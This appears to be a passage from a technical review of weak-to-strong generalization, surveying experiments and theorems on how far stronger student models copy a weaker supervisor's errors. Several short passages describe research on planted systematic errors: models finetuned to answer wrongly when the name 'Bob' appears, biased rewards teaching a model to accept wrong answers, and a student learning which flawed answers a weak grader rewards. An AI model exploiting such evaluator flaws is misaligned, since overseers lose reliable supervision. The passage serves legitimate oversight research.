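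Accuracy also explains a good part of why gains were larger when student and supervisor were less alike. The correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gains corresponds to about 72% of the variation in gains. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrinks to −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation. Students that started far behind their supervisors had more to gain and less in common with them, which probably produced part of the original correlation.

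### Errors among more capable models

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and found that the similarity of models' mistakes rose strongly with accuracy. One would expect the opposite if capability by itself made models' errors diverge. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's CAPA with others in its group, comparing only models from different developers to exclude similarities within model families.

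Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. The trend was steeper among models finetuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar finetuning data. It also appeared when similarity was measured by error consistency, but a measure of the distance between the models' probabilities was noisy and showed no clear trend.

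This does not contradict the OpenAI result. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, so both members of each pair improved together, while the OpenAI team kept the supervisor fixed and enlarged only the student. The finding still matters for future experiments, because supervisors and students that both improve are likely to share more errors before any weak-to-strong training, and raw error agreement will then overstate copying by more than it does now.

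### What rising accuracy leaves unexplained

The two-choice identity links agreement to accuracy but doesn't explain why either changes. One could equally say that larger students agree less with the weak model because they are more accurate, or the reverse, but neither statement explains why training on the weak labels had that outcome.

The training loss makes this puzzling. Suppose a supervisor with 60% accuracy gives hard labels, and its errors follow no pattern. A student that knew every correct answer would minimize its average loss by putting 60% on the correct answer each time, for a loss of 0.673. A student that knew nothing and put 50% on each answer would have a loss of 0.693. Knowing the truth therefore barely helps a student predict this supervisor's labels, and being confident about it increases the loss, to about 1.23 for a student that puts 95% on the correct answer. If the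 errors do follow a pattern, a student has to learn that pattern to get a much lower loss.

When the supervisor is 90% accurate, the correct answers are a far better guide to its labels. A student that knows them and gives each a probability of 90% reduces its loss to 0.325. A student that could also predict the supervisor's mistakes would have an even lower loss.

Larger students ended up with a higher cross-entropy loss on the supervisor's labels. This was not inevitable, because a large student could in principle predict the supervisor's errors and copy them even when it could produce the right answer. Burns and colleagues do not make clear whether the loss was higher across all test items or only on those the supervisor got wrong. If it was higher only on the errors, it could have been lower elsewhere, but overall agreement with the supervisor also fell, so a simple trade between the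 two kinds of item is unlikely.

EleutherAI points out that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at fitting the weak labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller models when finetuning data is limited, and that the outcome depends heavily on how easy those errors are to imitate.

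## Experiments that make the supervisor's errors easy or hard to predict

A large student may copy few of a small model's errors because it can't tell where they will occur. Suppose the small model misreads certain questions because of a quirk in how it represents words. If the student represents words differently, it may find nothing those questions have in common, and the errors will look like noise. An error is simulable if the student can predict it from the input, given what the student can represent.

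The predictability of a supervisor's errors matters even when the number of errors is the same. For example, two supervisors might each mislabel 30% of two-choice questions, one at random and the other on the longest 30%. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so training on them does not push a student away from the right answers on new questions. With length-based errors, a student can reduce its loss almost to zero by learning to give the wrong answer on long questions, but its accuracy then falls to 70%.

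Burns and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the real weak supervisor with artificial ones, whose errors they could control.

### Supervisors that a student can copy exactly

In one experiment, the team made sure the student could reproduce its supervisor perfectly. They ran SciQ, a set of science questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its features, the numbers the model uses internally to represent each question. They trained linear classifiers on these features, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The supervisors used only the first *k* features, while the students used more. A student with 500 features can exactly match a supervisor with 300 by giving the other 200 a weight of zero.

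The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the students. The students had extra features but were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they were repeating errors. Burns and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

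The team then made new labels by flipping correct answers at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these new labels became much more accurate than the labels. The features and label accuracy were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the lack of a pattern in the errors. This fits the theory in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), in which students correct their teacher when they can't fit its mistakes without making additional errors.

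In a third version, the team combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The students recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy and no more. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and 20% of its labels are flipped, the labels are 62% accurate. A student might get back to 70% by averaging out the random flips, but it would still make the supervisor's own errors. A student can therefore do better than the labels it trained on without correcting any of the predictable mistakes.

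In these experiments, the student can always copy the supervisor's errors because both use the same features from the same network. This may not be true of two language models of different sizes, so the result shows what happens when errors can be simulated, but not how easily a student could simulate a real small model's errors.

### Six labellers with the same error rate

In the next experiment, Burns and colleagues again finetuned whole language models. For each dataset, they prepared six sets of labels with the same number of errors, but on different examples.

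| Labeller | Where the labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Where a real small model makes mistakes |
| Random | On randomly chosen items |
| Longest prompt | On the items with the most characters |
| Shortest prompt | On the items with the fewest characters |
| Ceiling unsure | Where the strong ceiling is least confident |
| Ceiling confidently correct | Where the strong ceiling is right and most confident |

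Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between labellers, even though they were all equally accurate. Random errors were among those the student could easily avoid copying.

A student can predict the errors of the two length-based labellers without knowing anything about the subject. For the two labellers based on the ceiling's confidence, the effect of the errors depends on how they relate to what the student already knows. The student has little knowledge with which to correct a wrong label on a question it finds hard. When the labels are wrong on the clearest questions, it knows the right answers, but those are also the questions from which it could most easily have worked out what the task was.

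The team also tracked how often the student agreed with the labeller during training, on three datasets. With the longest-prompt labels, students learned the errors very quickly. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training, as students learned the task from the labels without learning the mistakes. With a real weak supervisor, students often improved at first and then started to learn its errors.

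That last pattern counts against the simplest version of the noise explanation. If a small model's errors were pure noise to the student, the student could learn nothing from them later in training that would carry over to test questions. The errors seem to be partly predictable but harder to learn than the task itself, so how much the student copies them depends on when training stops. The added loss term that rewards confidence reduced this late copying.

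### Putting the weak label in the prompt

In the most extreme experiment, the prompt already contained the supervisor's answer, so the student didn't need to predict it. The team added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every question, depending on the weak label, and then asked for the student's own answer. The table shows average PGR across the language tasks.

| Training method | Original prompts | Weak label in the prompt |
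|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Finetuning with the confidence term | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

For a supervisor with 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 80%, these averages would put the student's accuracy after ordinary finetuning at 64% with the original prompts and almost exactly 60% with the added sentence. With the confidence term, adding the sentence would lower accuracy from 76% to about 61%. The term still helped noticeably on several tasks, but on most tasks the students did little more than repeat the sentence.

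This is good evidence that large pretrained models have no general resistance to wrong labels. The students knew as much about the questions as before, but they copied the supervisor once there was an easy way to do it. However, they only had to read the supervisor's answer, which is much easier than working out what a supervisor would say about an unfamiliar question. The sentence was also in the test prompts, so the experiment does not show whether the students would have used their own knowledge without it.

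Together, the three experiments show that label accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a student will generalize. They don't show why larger students copied less in the main results, because they changed the errors rather than testing whether a given small model's errors become less predictable as the student grows.

### Fixed rules and random mistakes in later experiments

Later work has found a similar difference between model errors and random errors. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes transformers that learn from their own answers to problems such as addition. They still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the correct labels. With the same amount of data and training, their own wrong answers hurt performance more than random labels of comparable accuracy. The mistakes in those answers tended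 to fall near the last digits the model wrote, a pattern a student can learn. The student here is also the teacher after further training, so it can presumably represent whatever produced the mistakes.

Mislabelled examples from real use can be just as harmful. *AlleNoise* (2024) compares them with several kinds of artificial error in a large text-classification dataset, with 15% of labels wrong in each case. The model learned the real mistakes about as readily as correct labels, and its test accuracy was lowest when it trained on them.

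Errors can also do extra harm when only part of their pattern is predictable. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a 395-million-parameter model to choose from a list of options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Replacing 20% of the labels with random other options reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when each wrong label was instead the option that models most often confused with the right one.

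The model could not have predicted which of those labels were wrong, because Khan and Misri still picked them at random. It could only learn which wrong answer replaced which right one. On a question with 12 options, replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong answers leaves 80% on the right option and about 2% on each wrong one. Replacing them with a fixed partner puts the full 20% on one wrong option. The right answer is still the most common label, but the smaller margin matters when there are few examples. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri used the test items to choose the confusable pairs, which may exaggerate the difference.

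In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) varied the predictability of errors more finely. The models learned arithmetic from scratch, on texts in which right and wrong solutions were equally common. Krestnikov then divided the probability a model gave to the correct answer by the total probability it gave to that answer and all the wrong answers the error process could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score about 50%.

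| How the wrong answer was chosen | Correct answer's share, 418 million parameters | Correct answer's share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule applied throughout | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| From a table, using one digit of the problem | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| By a calculation using all the numbers in the problem | 56.1% | 54.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to weak-to-strong training. Its errors followed a fixed rule, but the models never learned the rule, and the result was close to that for random errors. So errors can be fully determined by the input and still act as noise for a model that hasn't learned the rule behind them. The noise explanation is therefore at least possible, even though a small model's mistakes are also determined by the input.

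The shares below 50% may mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer, rather than that they favoured the false system. In a 474-million-parameter model trained with the one-digit rule, the correct answer still received 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the rule selects. The result for single false rules also had an exception. A rule that corrupted only the first multiplication left the correct answer with a share of about 56% in an 86-million-parameter model.

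The shares hardly changed between the two model sizes in the table. The larger models were no better at ignoring predictable errors, and random errors affected both sizes about equally. But these models had no earlier knowledge of arithmetic, so they lacked the advantage that a pretrained student is supposed to have.

### Supervisors with a bias

A supervisor can also learn systematic errors from skewed training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this with image classifiers in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* In one of their four datasets, each type of bird usually appears against a particular background, and only 5% of the pictures break the pattern. A teacher trained on such data may rely on the background and so mislabel many of the exceptions.

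Students outperformed their teachers on all four datasets when the teacher's data and the pictures it labelled for the student had the same small share of unusual cases. But the gain shrank as Liu and colleagues raised the share of unusual cases in the student's data, up to half, though one would normally expect more balanced data to help. This is probably because the teacher's errors were concentrated in the unusual pictures, so adding more of those pictures gave the student more examples of the same mistake.

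This test is harder to interpret than the one with six labellers, because adding unusual pictures probably also made the labels less accurate overall. The result reversed when the supervisor had learned from balanced data, with gains growing as the student's pictures became more balanced. A student that sees too few unusual cases can learn on its own to rely on the background, even if its labels are mostly right, so a bias it shares with the supervisor was not necessarily copied.

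In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) planted biases in the feedback given to language models. They finetuned an eight-billion-parameter model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant. An automated judge rated 82% of the original model's answers as even-handed, but only about 50% after finetuning. When each training prompt described its article's slant and the test prompts asked for unbiased answers, the figure was 65%. The model had apparently learned to connect the bias with the descriptions. This method requires someone to know about the bias and describe it, so it can't be used on a weak supervisor's unknown errors.

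Their second experiment resembles the one with the weak label in the prompt. A model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and training rewarded it for accepting wrong answers as well as right ones. Its accuracy after training was 51.5%, about the same as before, so the biased rewards maintained a habit the model already had. Adding a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed raised average accuracy to 73.8%, although three of the nine runs did not improve.

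A cue in the prompt can mislead a model even when no wrong labels reward the model for following it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of solutions to maths problems and marked one solution in each pair at random, for instance by mentioning that a character agreed with it. Label-free methods for drawing out what a model knows often picked up this added feature instead of correctness. Students in weak-to-strong training might therefore follow a cue partly because it is prominent, and not only because the labels reward it.

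A model that learns a predictable error can still represent the right answer internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) finetuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers could usually still identify the right answer from the models' internal activity, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between prompts with truthful and untruthful answers. These models had also learned to answer correctly when the name was absent, which may have helped preserve the knowledge. A student trained only on a biased supervisor's labels would not get that training.

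Anthropic has suggested building more testbeds in which researchers plant systematic errors in the feedback. It compares the problem to a student learning which flawed answers a less intelligent teacher will grade highly. When researchers plant the errors, they know exactly what a model would have to learn to exploit them. But simple rules, such as agreeing with a named character, may be much easier to learn than the mistakes a small model makes by itself.

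### How predictable a small model's own errors are

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives direct evidence that a small language model's errors have a pattern. In it, a small network learned to predict whether a weak teacher's answer was right, using the teacher's internal activity as it finished the answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, the network scored the right one higher 83% to 92% of the time, depending on the subject. For general-knowledge questions, it worked on benchmarks other than the one it had trained on.

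A student has no access to the teacher's internal activity, so it has to predict the teacher's errors from its own representation of the question. On multiple-choice questions, it would also have to predict which wrong answer the teacher will give. The teacher's errors could therefore be quite predictable from its internal activity and still be as hard for a larger model to predict as noise.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also compared students trained on randomly selected weak labels, on labels their network classified as trustworthy, and on correct labels. The table shows average accuracy on five general-knowledge benchmarks. The teacher was the smallest model in each family, which scored 43.1% for OLMo2 and 52.6% for Qwen3.

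| Student | Weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels | Accuracy lost with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 49.0% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 0.6 points |
| OLMo2 7B | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
| OLMo2 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.2% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 2.7 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 2.1 points |
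| Qwen3 8B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 1.0 point |

The Qwen3 results fit the noise explanation fairly well. Judging by the teacher's accuracy, nearly half of its labels were probably wrong, yet the largest student scored only one point lower than when trained on correct answers. The OLMo2 results are less encouraging, because the drop was bigger for larger students. Filtering out most of the wrong labels reversed nearly all of the drop, so the errors seem to have caused it, although the filter also tended to favour easier questions.

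However, lost accuracy doesn't show that a student copied its teacher's errors. The largest OLMo2 student scored 73.8% before any finetuning and 74.7% after training on the weak labels. It may have learned very little from those labels, rather than learning the teacher's mistakes. Measuring error agreement between student and teacher would help to distinguish these possibilities.

A more direct test would be to train models of several sizes to predict, from the question alone, which wrong answers a fixed small model will give, and measure how well they do on new questions. If the noise explanation accounts for the trend with size, larger models should do no better than smaller ones, and perhaps worse. If they do better, larger students copy errors less for some other reason, such as learning the task before they have time to learn the errors.

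## Mathematical accounts of which errors a student inherits

Several groups have proved theorems about how much of a supervisor's error a student inherits. Most describe a simple kind of finetuning, in which the pretrained network stays frozen and training adjusts only a final layer that combines the network's features into an answer. The theorems are useful here if they predict that larger students copy fewer errors, and if their assumptions are close enough to how people finetune a whole language model.

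### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student improves on its supervisor by at least its misfit, the distance between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. They studied tasks where the answer is a number. Let *f* be the truth, *g* the supervisor's predictions and *s* the student's, and let d(*u*, *v*) be the average of (*u* − *v*)² over all inputs. The bound is

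d(*s*, *f*) ≤ d(*g*, *f*) − d(*s*, *g*)

The student's error is therefore at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The theorem has three conditions. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The true function must be in the set. Training must find the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's predictions.

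The proof treats training as a projection. Picture the functions the student can learn as a region, with the supervisor's predictions at a point outside it. Training puts the student at the nearest point of the region, and the truth is somewhere else inside. Expanding the square gives

d(*g*, *f*) = d(*s*, *g*) + d(*s*, *f*) + 2 × the average of (*g* − *s*)(*s* − *f*)

so the bound holds if the last term is not negative. To see that it isn't, move the student a small fraction *t* of the way towards the truth. Convexity keeps it inside the region, and its squared distance from the supervisor changes by

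2*t* × the average of (*g* − *s*)(*s* − *f*) + *t*² × d(*s*, *f*)

The change can't be negative, because the student started at the nearest point. When *t* is very small, the second part is negligible, so the average in the first part can't be negative either. Geometrically, this means the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the final layer can take any weights, the region is flat and the angle is exactly 90 degrees. The student's error then equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

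In simulations with small networks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain and the misfit were almost the same. The bound was less exact for real data on the properties of molecules. In one dataset, the supervisor that produced the best student gave a bound of 0.90, but the student's error was higher, at 1.07. In another, some bounds were negative, which a squared error cannot be. The students could not represent the truth exactly and had limited data, both of which loosen the bound. It was still useful for ranking supervisors, since choosing the one with the smallest difference between error and misfit produced the best student on two of the three molecular datasets.

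A large misfit can also mean that the student has lost accuracy. This happened in the team's simulations when they swapped the roles, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one. It also happened with the original roles when they cut the pretraining data sharply, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. In both cases, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. In this theory, a student's strength depends on the quality of its features, and size helps only if it improves them.

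The bound also doesn't apply to counts of right and wrong answers. In the rough figures for OpenAI's language tasks, a supervisor with 60% accuracy and its student disagreed on 18% of items. If that disagreement counted as misfit, the bound would limit the student's error rate to 40% − 18% = 22%, but at those rates it was 34% because the student also disagreed with some of the supervisor's right answers. On two-choice questions, this version of the bound holds only if the student keeps all of the supervisor's right answers.

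Finetuning a whole language model breaks the convexity condition, because usually no single setting of the parameters produces the average of two finetuned models' outputs. This may not matter much, since gain still tracked misfit when Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex sets of functions. The other two conditions may be more of a problem. The strong ceilings in OpenAI's experiments were not perfect, which suggests that the strong models could not represent the true function, and short finetuning runs need not find the closest fit to the weak labels.

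### Extending the bound to cross-entropy

Language models choose between answers, and their training usually minimises cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a similar bound for this case. Their measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the student gives "yes" a probability of *p* and the supervisor gives it *w*, the divergence is

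KL(*p*‖*w*) = *p* log(*p*/*w*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *w*))

The student's cross-entropy loss against the truth is then at most the supervisor's loss minus the average of this divergence.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two probabilities. If the student puts 90% on "yes" and the supervisor 70%, KL(*p*‖*w*) is about 0.116, while KL(*w*‖*p*) is about 0.154. The theorem requires training to minimise KL(*p*‖*w*). Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises KL(*w*‖*p*) instead, so language models finetuned in the usual way don't meet this requirement. With hard labels, KL(*p*‖*w*) is also infinite unless the student is as certain as the label. The theorem therefore can't cover students like OpenAI's chess models.

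An ordinary final layer that outputs probabilities also violates the convexity condition. Mulgund and Pabbaraju addressed this by averaging the outputs of *k* such layers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*. They used *k* = 100 in most of their experiments.

Their tests provide some independent evidence, in open-weight models, for the trend with size that Burns and colleagues found. They used the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise the three larger ones on four language datasets, training only the final layers. On all four, misfit on test items rose with each step up in student size, and the student's loss against the correct answers fell. The evidence is limited because the range of sizes is narrow, the training objective is unusual, and misfit is not the same as error agreement.

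The misfit was consistently larger than the gain, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the discrepancy to the assumption that the student can represent the truth, because their students had a substantial loss even when trained on correct labels. The results fit the theory better when the researchers replaced the truth with the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels.

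*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a version of the bound that averages over the randomness in training both models and adds a leftover term. The original bound is the case where this term is zero or negative.

### Why capacity alone predicts better copying

The misfit bound links less copying to better accuracy, but it doesn't explain why larger students should have more misfit. A simple argument suggests they should have less.

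Suppose a larger student can learn every function that a smaller one can, and some others. When each fits the weak labels as closely as it can, the larger student's misfit will be no greater than the smaller one's, because it can learn the same function. If the extra capacity reduced the misfit in the earlier example from 0.12 to 0.05, the bound on the student's error would rise from 0.18 to 0.25. A student that could represent the supervisor's function would copy it exactly, and the bound would then guarantee no improvement.

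This argument doesn't stop accuracy from rising with size. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied students that find the closest linear fit to their labels, and showed that the student's squared error has two parts:

student's error = floor + inherited error

The floor is the error the student would have even with correct labels, and the inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express. Extra capacity lowers the floor and raises the inherited error, so a larger student can be more accurate even though it copies more of the supervisor's error. For example, a small student might have a floor of 0.20 and inherit 0.05, for a total of 0.25, while a larger one has a floor of 0.05 and inherits 0.12, for a total of 0.17.

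So extra capacity can explain rising accuracy, but not a worse fit to the weak labels. OpenAI's linear classifiers behaved as the argument predicts. In the full language models, something other than capacity must have changed with size. Larger models may learn different features in pretraining, so that finetuning a large model can't easily produce every function that finetuning a small one can. Or finetuning may stop before it reaches the closest fit, or have too few labels to find it.

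The GPT-2 experiments are compatible with both explanations. The larger models gave the final layer more features, yet it fit the supervisor's answers less closely, so the features must have been less suited to reproducing those answers or the training must have used them less fully. The second is a real possibility because Mulgund and Pabbaraju penalised large weights and used an objective that is difficult to minimise.

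### Errors the student's features can express

Theories based on features divide the supervisor's error into parts the student can reproduce and parts it cannot. A small invented example has three uncorrelated features, each with an average squared value of 1. The supervisor can use the first and second features, and the student can use the first and third. Each feature's weight is how much it counts towards the answer.

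| Who can use the feature | True weight | Supervisor's weight | Student's weight | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Supervisor only | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Student only | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The student gives the shared feature too much weight because the supervisor does. It avoids the error on the supervisor's private feature because it can't represent that feature, so the error looks like noise in the labels. With a limited number of labels, a little of that noise would remain, but it would average out as the number of labels grew. The misfit is 0.12, so the totals match the earlier example.

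The student could use the third feature, and would give it the right weight if it learned from correct labels. But the supervisor doesn't use this feature, so the weak labels don't depend on it. The closest fit to those labels gives the feature a weight of zero, which means the student inherits the supervisor's omission.

If the student gained the supervisor's private feature and kept all its own, it would reproduce the weak labels exactly and have an error of 0.30. On this account, larger students copy fewer errors only if their features differ more from the supervisor's.

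Two supervisors with the same accuracy can pass on very different amounts of error. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, so in the second the student is worse than its supervisor. These numbers are consistent with the student having a minimum error of 2 and the supervisor's error having two parts, 1 and 4. The student would inherit only the smaller part in the first situation and only the larger part in the second.

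The amount of disagreement between student and supervisor, called the misfit, can't show whether the student has improved on the supervisor unless the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same student, the same weak labels and a misfit of 1, but a different truth in each. The student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. No amount of unlabelled data could distinguish the two situations, so finding out whether the training had helped would require correct labels.

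#### Errors from noise in the supervisor's training

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, worked out how much of the supervisor's error a student inherits when that error comes from random noise in the labels the supervisor trained on. Let *d*ₛ and *d*_w be the numbers of feature directions that the student and the supervisor use for the task, let *m* be the number they share, and let *N* be the number of weak labels. The student keeps this fraction of the supervisor's noise:

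[*m* + (*d*ₛ/*N*)(*d*_w − *m*)] / *d*_w

The student inherits all of the noise in the shared directions. In the supervisor's other directions, only a fraction *d*ₛ/*N* survives.

In their simulations, the student had 100 directions and the supervisor 200. With 10,000 weak labels, the formula gives an inherited share of about 6% if the two models have 10 directions in common, and about 46% if they have 90. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a model that identifies a car's brand from its logo and another that uses the car's shape. Mistakes about shape are mostly unrelated to the logo, so a student that uses logos will treat them as noise.

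This account could explain why larger models copy fewer errors, provided that their better pretraining also makes the task simpler for them to represent. Dong and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which stronger pretrained models needed fewer directions for a new task. A student with only 50 directions can share at most 50 with its supervisor, so in the same example it would inherit at most about 25% of the noise.

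The experiments so far support the role of shared directions better than the role of student size. Dong and colleagues trained the final layer of one image model to guess people's ages from photographs, using labels from five other models. The student tended to recover more of the performance gap when it shared fewer directions with its supervisor. It also recovered more when the team added noise to the training labels, as expected if the gain came from averaging out noise. But they kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor, so the experiment did not test the effect of student size.

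For language models, the most doubtful assumption is that noise causes most of the supervisor's errors. A small model gets many questions wrong because it lacks the ability to answer them, even with clean training data. For such systematic errors, the theory guarantees only that the student's error will not be much larger than the supervisor's. In a simulation with little noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

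When Goel and colleagues retrained their models on different data, one in ten predictions changed, which gives a rough idea of how much of the error is random. On a two-choice question, a changed prediction is wrong in one of the two runs, so about 5% of the answers in each run were errors that the other run didn't make. If the supervisors, which were wrong on about 21% of items, varied as much, about a quarter of their errors depended on which examples they were trained on.

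#### Errors from what the supervisor cannot represent

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied errors caused by the limits of the supervisor's features, such as the omission in the third row of the table. They measured how far the student's predictions are from those of the strong ceiling. This gap is approximately the part of the correct answers that the student's features can express but the supervisor's can't.

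In the theory of Dong and colleagues, overlap between the two models' features is harmful because shared directions pass the supervisor's noise on to the student. Overlap helps in the theory of Xue and colleagues, where a supervisor whose features cover more of the student's leaves fewer omissions to inherit. In both theories, the student inherits whatever part of the error its own features can express, so whether similar features are good or bad depends on where the supervisor's errors come from.

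Xue and colleagues also give an example in which the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training and still improves on them. The right answer is a random number *y* with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The supervisor has only a blurred version of it, in which 60% of the variance is signal and 40% is unrelated noise, and its best prediction works out as

0.6*y* + 0.49*z*

where *z* is the noise, also with a variance of 1. The supervisor's squared error is 0.16 from underestimating *y* and 0.24 from the noise, or 0.40 in total. The student has a feature that gives *y* exactly. On new examples it predicts about 0.6*y*, for an error of 0.16. It has inherited the underestimate but not the noise.

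The student also has a very large number of weak random features, which let it memorise the noise in its training labels with almost no effect on new inputs, a pattern researchers call benign overfitting. Its misfit is therefore close to zero on the training examples and about 0.24 on new ones, and the misfit on new examples equals its gain over the supervisor.

A student can inherit an error and still answer correctly. If the task were only to say whether *y* is positive, the supervisor in this example would be wrong about 22% of the time, but the student would almost never be wrong, because 0.6*y* always has the same sign as *y*.

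For a fixed supervisor, this theory suggests that a student with richer features will fall further short of its ceiling, because it can express more of what the supervisor leaves out. That fits the accuracy results from OpenAI's language tasks, which suggest that excess error agreement rose with student size. The theory can explain the fall in raw error agreement only through the larger student's higher ceiling.

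These theories assume that finetuning fits a linear function to fixed features. Li and Cai note that nonlinear finetuning breaks their version of the assumption. Xue and colleagues found that their own theory still had some predictive value in practice. They used it to build a measure, which requires no task labels, of how much of the student's feature space the supervisor fails to cover. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error even when they finetuned all of the language model Qwen-7B on labels from 28 smaller models. However, the researchers had to choose some of the measure's settings, and this test, too, varied the supervisor but not the student.

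### When copying a mistake would spoil other answers

The theory of Lang and colleagues concerns right and wrong labels instead of numerical predictions. Its main condition, expansion, informally requires that examples with wrong labels have many neighbours with right ones. Neighbours are inputs similar enough that a good student should treat them alike. A student that does so can't copy a mistake without also getting some of the neighbours wrong.

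Suppose ten training questions are rewordings of a single question, and the supervisor answers seven correctly and three incorrectly. A student that gives the same answer to all ten matches the most labels by choosing the right answer, so it corrects all three mistakes. A student that treats each wording separately can match all ten labels, including the three mistakes.

The same process can also add errors. If the supervisor gets seven of the ten wrong, the consistent student will fit the labels best by getting all ten wrong. This is why the condition requires most neighbours of a mistake to have correct labels.

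A larger student could strengthen or weaken this mechanism. It may be better at recognising when differently worded questions mean the same thing, which would give each mistake more correctly labelled neighbours. It may also be better at telling similar questions apart, which would make individual mistakes easier to fit. The mechanism could explain why larger students copy errors less only if the first effect outweighs the second. Researchers could check by giving students of several sizes the same questions in different words and measuring how consistently they answer.

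The assumption that the student treats neighbours alike fails for language models, since small changes in wording can change their answers. Xue and colleagues object that this account only covers students that fail to fit the wrong labels in training. It leaves out benign overfitting, where the student learns the wrong labels but doesn't repeat the errors on new questions. The students Goel and colleagues tested seem to have done some of both, since they copied only some of the errors in training and a smaller share on test items.

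### Student width in random-feature models

A random-feature model passes each input through a set of fixed random functions and learns only how to weight the results. Its width is the number of these functions, so theorists can vary its size precisely. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a supervisor and a student of this kind, both trained with a penalty on large weights.

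They studied how quickly each model's error falls as the supervisor gets more correctly labelled examples. If the error is proportional to *n*^(−γ), where *n* is the number of examples, then γ is the scaling exponent, and a larger γ means that the error falls faster. The best exponent either model can reach is

γ = 2α*r* / (1 + 2α*r*), for *r* up to 1

Here α describes how quickly the features weaken, and *r* describes how much the truth depends on the strongest ones. With α = 2 and *r* = 0.5, the best exponent is 2/3, so eight times as many examples reduce the error to a quarter.

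A student can't improve on the exponent of a supervisor that already reaches this optimum. The gains come from supervisors with a poorly chosen width or penalty. In some cases the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all with more data, but a well-tuned student trained only on its labels still reaches the best exponent. In an earlier analysis of linear regression without a penalty, training on a supervisor's labels could reduce error but could not improve the exponent.

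The effect of width depends on the kind of error the supervisor makes:

| Main source of the supervisor's error | Width the student needs to improve the exponent |
|---|---|
| Bias: the supervisor's model is too limited to capture the truth | Wider than the supervisor |
| Variance: the supervisor has fitted noise, and the supply of weak labels is unlimited | Narrower than the supervisor |

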